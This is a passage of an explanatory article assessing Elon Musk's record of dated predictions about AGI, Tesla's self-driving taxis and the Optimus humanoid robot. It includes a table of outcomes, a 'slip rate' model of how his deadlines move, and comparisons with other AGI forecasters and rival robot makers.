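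Boston Dynamics and Google are separate companies, so they have to agree on who pays for the robots and who keeps the data. Tesla's supporters could fairly say that one company under one chief executive will move faster, but the argument is weaker because Grok belongs to SpaceX. Tesla has to negotiate for it, much as Boston Dynamics has to negotiate with Google for Gemini.

The Chinese companies also have customers, which Tesla won't have before the end of 2027. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places, 东方财富网 reported. People there ask unexpected questions and stand in the way. The robots' tasks are usually simple, but their makers find out every day what goes wrong in places they don't control. The Chinese companies are also close to most of the world's gear and motor suppliers.

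New rivals also keep appearing. CNN reported that Morgan Stanley expects a $5 trillion market for humanoids by 2050, and even a small share of that would be worth a great deal to a company no one considers a rival today. In early December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub reported that Amazon had built a robot model with 62 billion parameters and was already running it on 500 robots. Robots in an Amazon warehouse don't need to look human, but if the model turns out to be general, Amazon could buy humanoid bodies from any company that sells them.

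## Musk's record of dated predictions

Musk has been giving dates for self-driving cars, AGI and useful robots for more than ten years, and he has missed most of them. His post of 4 March 2026 set no deadline that he could miss, but critics cited the earlier predictions as a reason not to believe it.

### The critics' case

On the day of the post, Electrek wrote that Musk had been "wrong every single time" and described a pattern in which he makes a bold prediction, misses it and quietly moves the date. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and he later moved the date to 2026. He said in 2016 that every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving, and from 2019 to 2025 he promised each year that Tesla would deliver it by December. In March 2026 Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin still had only about 30 cars, which carried safety monitors and were mostly idle most of the time. Electrek also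 reported that in January 2026 Musk called the design of the AI5 chip "almost done", six months after calling it "finished".

Molla made a milder version of the same argument in Sherwood News. In April 2024 Musk had predicted AGI within two years, a deadline that was one month away when Molla wrote. In October 2025 he gave xAI's Grok 5 a 10% chance of becoming the first AGI, and in December he said xAI could get there in 2026. Molla added that neither FSD nor Optimus showed anything resembling general intelligence.

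Musk's original statements support most of this. In the April 2024 interview, he expected AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as Morris reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (2024). Molla held him to two years, which was generous because that was his outer limit. A month later, a Google employee asked him how long AGI would take, and he replied "Next year", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025). The 2016 claim about hardware failed, since Musk now admits that even a later computer wasn't good enough.

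Electrek's claim about self-driving is also nearly right. The evidence for it is weakest for 2024. That January, Musk said other carmakers would probably see the value of licensing FSD that year, and by October he was already talking about 2025.

But "every single time" goes too far. When Electrek published, Musk's forecasts for 2026 had almost ten months left, and he had written in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI hadn't arrived by 2029. Some of Electrek's other examples, such as his remark that Tesla's cars have "a mind", give no date and no way to test them. Musk has also met a few of his dates. In June 2025 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by the 28th, and one did. In January 2026 he said production of the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, would start in April, and it did, though very slowly.

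In September, Marcus (2026), whose 2022 wager Musk never answered, compared the April 2024 forecast with a newer one in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Musk had written on 31 August 2026 that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus considered this the old prediction with a new date. He had offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and heard nothing back.

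The new version is also narrower, because Musk limited it to work "that doesn't require shaping atoms", which excludes the kind of work he promised from Tesla in March. Three weeks later he forecast more broadly that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027 or at the latest in 2028, as Jin reported in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026). If "all fields" includes cooking and plumbing, this comes close to a date for AGI in a robot, but Musk didn't tie it to Tesla.

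### What Musk predicted and what happened

The outcomes in this table are as of early December 2026.

| Subject | Said | Due | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | July 2020 | July 2025 | AI "vastly smarter" than people | Missed |
| AGI | May 2022 | 2029 | AGI | Not yet due |
| AGI | April 2024 | End of 2025 | AI smarter than any one human | Missed |
| AGI | May 2024 | 2025 | AGI | Missed |
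| AGI | December 2025 | Perhaps 2026 | AGI from xAI | Open |
| AGI | January 2026 | Perhaps end of 2026, at the latest 2027 | AI smarter than any human | Open |
| Self-driving | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Los Angeles to New York without a touch | Missed |
| Self-driving | April 2019 | 2020 | More than a million robotaxis | Missed |
| Self-driving | July 2020 | End of 2020 | Basic functions for full autonomy | Missed |
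| Self-driving | January 2021 | End of 2021 | More reliable than a person | Missed |
| Self-driving | July 2023 | End of 2023 | Better than a person | Missed |
| Self-driving | October 2024 | 2025 | No supervision in Texas and California | Missed, but Texas followed in 2026 |
| Self-driving | January 2025 | June 2025 | Paid driverless rides in Austin | On time, but with a monitor in the car |
| Self-driving | July 2025 | End of 2025 | Robotaxis for about half of Americans | Missed |
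| Self-driving | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Driverless cars in dozens of major cities | Eight cities |
| Optimus | April 2022 | 2023 | First version in production | Missed |
| Optimus | April 2024 | End of 2025 | First outside sales | Missed |
| Optimus | July 2024 | 2026 | High production for other companies | No outside deliveries yet |
| Optimus | January 2025 | Second half of 2026 | First outside deliveries | None yet |
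| Optimus | March 2025 | End of 2025 | 5,000 robots | A few hundred |
| Optimus | January 2026 | End of 2027 | Sales to the public | Not yet due |
| Optimus | December 2026 | About the end of 2027 | First outside deliveries | Not yet due |

The 2020 forecast comes from Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, which lists 44 failed forecasts by 30 people. Musk has six entries, more than anyone else.

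The table leaves out many of his statements about cars. Between January 2016 and January 2026 he made at least 31 that included a date, and three of those are still open. Of the other 28, two came true, three came partly true and 23 failed outright. He often repeated roughly the same promise a year later, so these weren't 28 independent tests, but it's still a very poor record.

Musk's confidence in a forecast has made little difference to whether it came true. In February 2019 he promised complete self-driving that year and added, "That is not a question mark". In July 2023 he made another forecast but said he had been wrong before and might be wrong again. Both forecasts failed. When investors sued Tesla over such statements, its lawyers argued that the statements were "corporate puffery", meaning vague optimism that investors shouldn't rely on. A judge agreed and dismissed the case in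 2024.

Musk usually hedges his AGI forecasts more. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI "might" be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and "no later than next year" (World Economic Forum). The word "might" makes the first date hard to prove wrong, so only the 2027 deadline tests his accuracy. He ended the interview by saying that for quality of life, it is "better to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong".

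In less than two years, Musk moved the date for selling Optimus to outside customers from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. He had also hoped to produce the robot in high volume for other companies in 2026, but in January of that year he warned that the early production rate would be "agonizingly slow", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout* (2026).

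Since then Musk has kept the date, as Hale noted, but has promised less. At Davos he expected to sell the public a very reliable robot by the end of 2027, and said, "You can basically ask it to do anything you'd like". By December the plan was to sell to industrial companies first.

### How fast the dates move

A list of misses treats a forecast that is a month late the same as one that is ten years late. The **slip rate** measures how quickly a date moves:

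slip rate = (new date − old date) / (time between the two forecasts)

A rate of 0 means the predicted date hasn't changed. At a rate of 1, the date moves back a year for every year that passes, so something predicted to be a year away is still predicted to be a year away next year. Between 0 and 1, the predicted wait gets shorter, but by less than a year each year. A negative rate means the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

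In May 2024, Musk said "next year", which meant the end of 2025 at the latest. In January 2026, 20 months later, he said the end of 2026. His date had slipped 12 months in 20, a slip rate of 0.6 months per month.

If the rate stayed constant, the wait from the second forecast would be

wait = time left / (1 − slip rate)

In January 2026, Musk's predicted date for AI smarter than any human was 11 months away. Dividing 11 by 0.4 gives 27.5 months, which would put its arrival around the middle of 2028.

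That answer looks more precise than it is. Here is what happens with other reasonable readings of his words:

| Earlier forecast | Date given in January 2026 | Slip rate | Arrival at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, read as end of 2025 | End of 2026 | 0.6 | Mid-2028 |
| May 2024, read as mid-2025 | End of 2026 | 0.9 | 2035 |
| April 2024, "within two years" | End of 2026 | 0.4 | Mid-2027 |
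| July 2020, within five years | End of 2026 | 0.3 | Spring 2027 |
| May 2024, read as end of 2025 | End of 2027, the outer limit | 1.2 | Never |

Any two points give a rate, even if there is no regular pattern. Musk also gives his predictions in calendar years, so his dates tend to move 12 months at a time, and the rate depends heavily on when someone asked him. His wording also changes, and "AGI", "smarter than any one human" and "superhuman at anything digital" are different milestones.

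More data points don't settle the question. From January to August 2026, Musk's predicted date moved from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, a rate of about 1.6 months per month elapsed. Then on 22 November he wrote on X that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item reposted on a forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026). Taken literally, his post moved the date 13 months earlier in under three months, a rate of about −5. He may just have been excited about a new version of FSD, which he had greeted with the same slogan, "Welcome to the singularity".

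One of Musk's forecasts has stayed about five years away. In April 2024, he thought AI would be smarter than all people combined in five years. At Davos 21 months later, he said it would happen by 2030 or 2031, "call it five years from now".

Musk's predictions about self-driving can be used to test this method. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in October 2024 he expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California during 2025. His predicted date had slipped 96 months in 106 months, or about 0.9 months per month. Someone who extrapolated this in October 2024 would have expected driverless Teslas in about 2037, but Tesla began giving a few rides in Austin with no employee in the car only 15 months later. The extrapolation was far too pessimistic for a small service in one city, but it could still prove right for a car that can take its owner anywhere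 while he sleeps, which is what Musk had promised.

### Late, but not never

Several of Musk's other products have also been late. Tesla reached its production target for the Model 3 about half a year late, brought out the Cybertruck more than two years late and started making its electric lorry, the Semi, three years late. The new Roadster sports car, which Musk planned for 2020, still isn't in production, and Tesla now plans it for 2028.

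Driverless taxis are the most relevant case because, like humanoid robots, they depend on an AI that acts in the physical world. In April 2019 Musk expected them the following year, at most 20 months away. Tesla gave its first rides in Austin without an employee on board after 81 months, about four times as long, and used a handful of cars rather than the more than one million he had promised.

The service has grown a lot since Electrek described it in March. By October 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven more than 3.3 million miles without supervision. The taxis operate in Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Cybercabs joined the service in September and made up half of the Texas fleet by the end of October. Tesla also planned to add them in Miami in December and wants to expand to Las Vegas and Arizona next, 刘 reported.

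Tesla has had some success with driverless taxis, but 3.3 million miles is only about as far as 245 average American drivers travel in a year. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 80 to 90 million miles, so a fleet could drive 3.3 million miles without a death and still be much more dangerous than a human driver. In the San Francisco area, Tesla's taxis still carry a human supervisor. When a Cybercab gets stuck, Tesla's staff have to move it remotely, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that the software to let a private owner do so wasn't finished. Musk said at Davos in January that robotaxis would be "very, very widespread" in the United States by the end of the year, which is hard to reconcile with a service in eight cities in two states.

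Regulators cause some of the delay. At Davos Musk also hoped that Europe would approve the supervised version of FSD in February, and China at about the same time. In December he still hoped for approval across the EU and in China that month. Over those ten months, the date he hoped for slipped by about ten months, and Tesla can't fully control it. A household robot would probably need approvals too, although a factory robot in Tesla's own building needs far fewer.

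### Most forecasters were too slow

Musk's optimism about AI looks less foolish next to other people's forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

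In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd wrote that AI seems to have done it in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. If so, Musk's "end of next year" was less than a year too early for superhuman mathematics, while the researchers' median was about 28 years too late. However, Musk had promised AI smarter than any human in general, and mathematics is only one part of that.

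The critics have also made wrong predictions. According to Todd, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Brooks, who has consistently doubted humanoid robots, is on Keenable's list because he expected the era of deep learning to end by 2020.

Todd's title exaggerates slightly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey about benchmarks for 2025 in which the median forecast was mostly accurate. Respondents expected AI to score 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. However, they underestimated progress in cybersecurity by 20 percentage points. None of these forecasts were about robots.

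At Davos, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human within 11 months. If his AI forecasts were about as reliable as those of other company leaders, Todd's rule would stretch that to between 11 and 33 months, or between the end of 2026 and the autumn of 2028. His forecasts about cars, which have more in common with robots than chatbots do, have been off by much more than the rule allows.

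### When others expect AGI

Some well-informed people now give dates close to Musk's. In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, Digg reported. Legg has named dates around 2028 since at least 2011, so his forecast has barely slipped in 15 years. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal in October. He uses a more demanding definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

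The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its dates earlier twice this year. By April its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had changed his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). His date moved about 18 months earlier in about three months, a slip rate of about −6.

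Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went further in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks and automate all office work will arrive before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of help from AI.

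So Musk's current date for digital work, the end of 2027, is optimistic but no longer unusual. This comparison doesn't extend to the robot, because Legg and Hassabis define AGI by cognitive abilities, and Lifland and colleagues mean AI that can do office work. The Metaculus question does include a physical task, and forecasters there expect success in 2030. These forecasts also give no reason to expect Tesla or xAI to be first. The most influential evidence behind the forecasts with the shortest timelines comes from Anthropic, which competes with xAI.

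### What late dates say about who is first

Musk's March claim is about who will be first, so Tesla's delays matter only relative to its rivals' delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tesla plans to have a general robot in two years and a rival plans to have one in three. If Tesla takes twice as long as planned and the rival takes one and a half times as long, Tesla still finishes first, after four years rather than four and a half. If Tesla instead takes four times as long as planned, as it did with the taxis, it finishes after eight years, well behind the rival.

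Musk's companies have been late and still beaten their competitors. SpaceX has missed many of his dates, including a flight to Mars that he once expected by 2024. But it landed the booster of an orbital rocket in December 2015, almost ten years before Blue Origin became the next company to do so.

Tesla's driverless taxis arrived late, and after Waymo's. In November 2018 Musk predicted full self-driving for the following year and said he didn't think anyone else was on track to do it by then. He was right that nobody else would do it in 2019. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, more than five years before Tesla carried anyone without an employee on board. By July 2025 Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver. Tesla's supporters object that Waymo relies on detailed maps and expensive sensors, while Tesla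 is building a system that should work anywhere. That may matter eventually, but so far Tesla's taxis also work only in selected cities.

This comparison weakens Musk's claim more than the missed dates do. If driving had simply been harder than everyone thought, Waymo would have been just as late. Waymo's lead suggests part of the delay came from Tesla's choices, such as relying on cameras alone, and Tesla is using much of the same approach for Optimus. Still, one loss and one win are too few to show how often Musk's companies come first.

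Musk's rivals in AI also miss dates. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one of the five forecasts settled by September had come true. The misses included forecasts by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by 2025, by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then, and by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Keenable lists two misses each for Amodei and Altman. Neither list is a fair sample, because the Ledger covers the loudest predictions and Keenable includes only failures, so someone who makes more predictions will usually have more entries. Amodei's and Altman's companies also don't sell humanoids, so their misses are weak evidence of whether Boston Dynamics or Figure will be late.

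Musk has used "for sure" and "confident" about things that happened years late or never, so readers can infer very little about the odds from the "probably" in his post. This is a reason to ignore his confidence, but not to assume the opposite of what he says. That leaves what is known about Tesla's robots and everyone else's as the basis for judging his claim.

In September 2026, Musk said he was "cautiously optimistic" that SpaceX's AI division could match GPT-6 or Claude Fable in two to three months, and that it could take first place in frontier AI in about six months if it kept speeding up, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026). Readers can check the first-place prediction around the end of March 2027.
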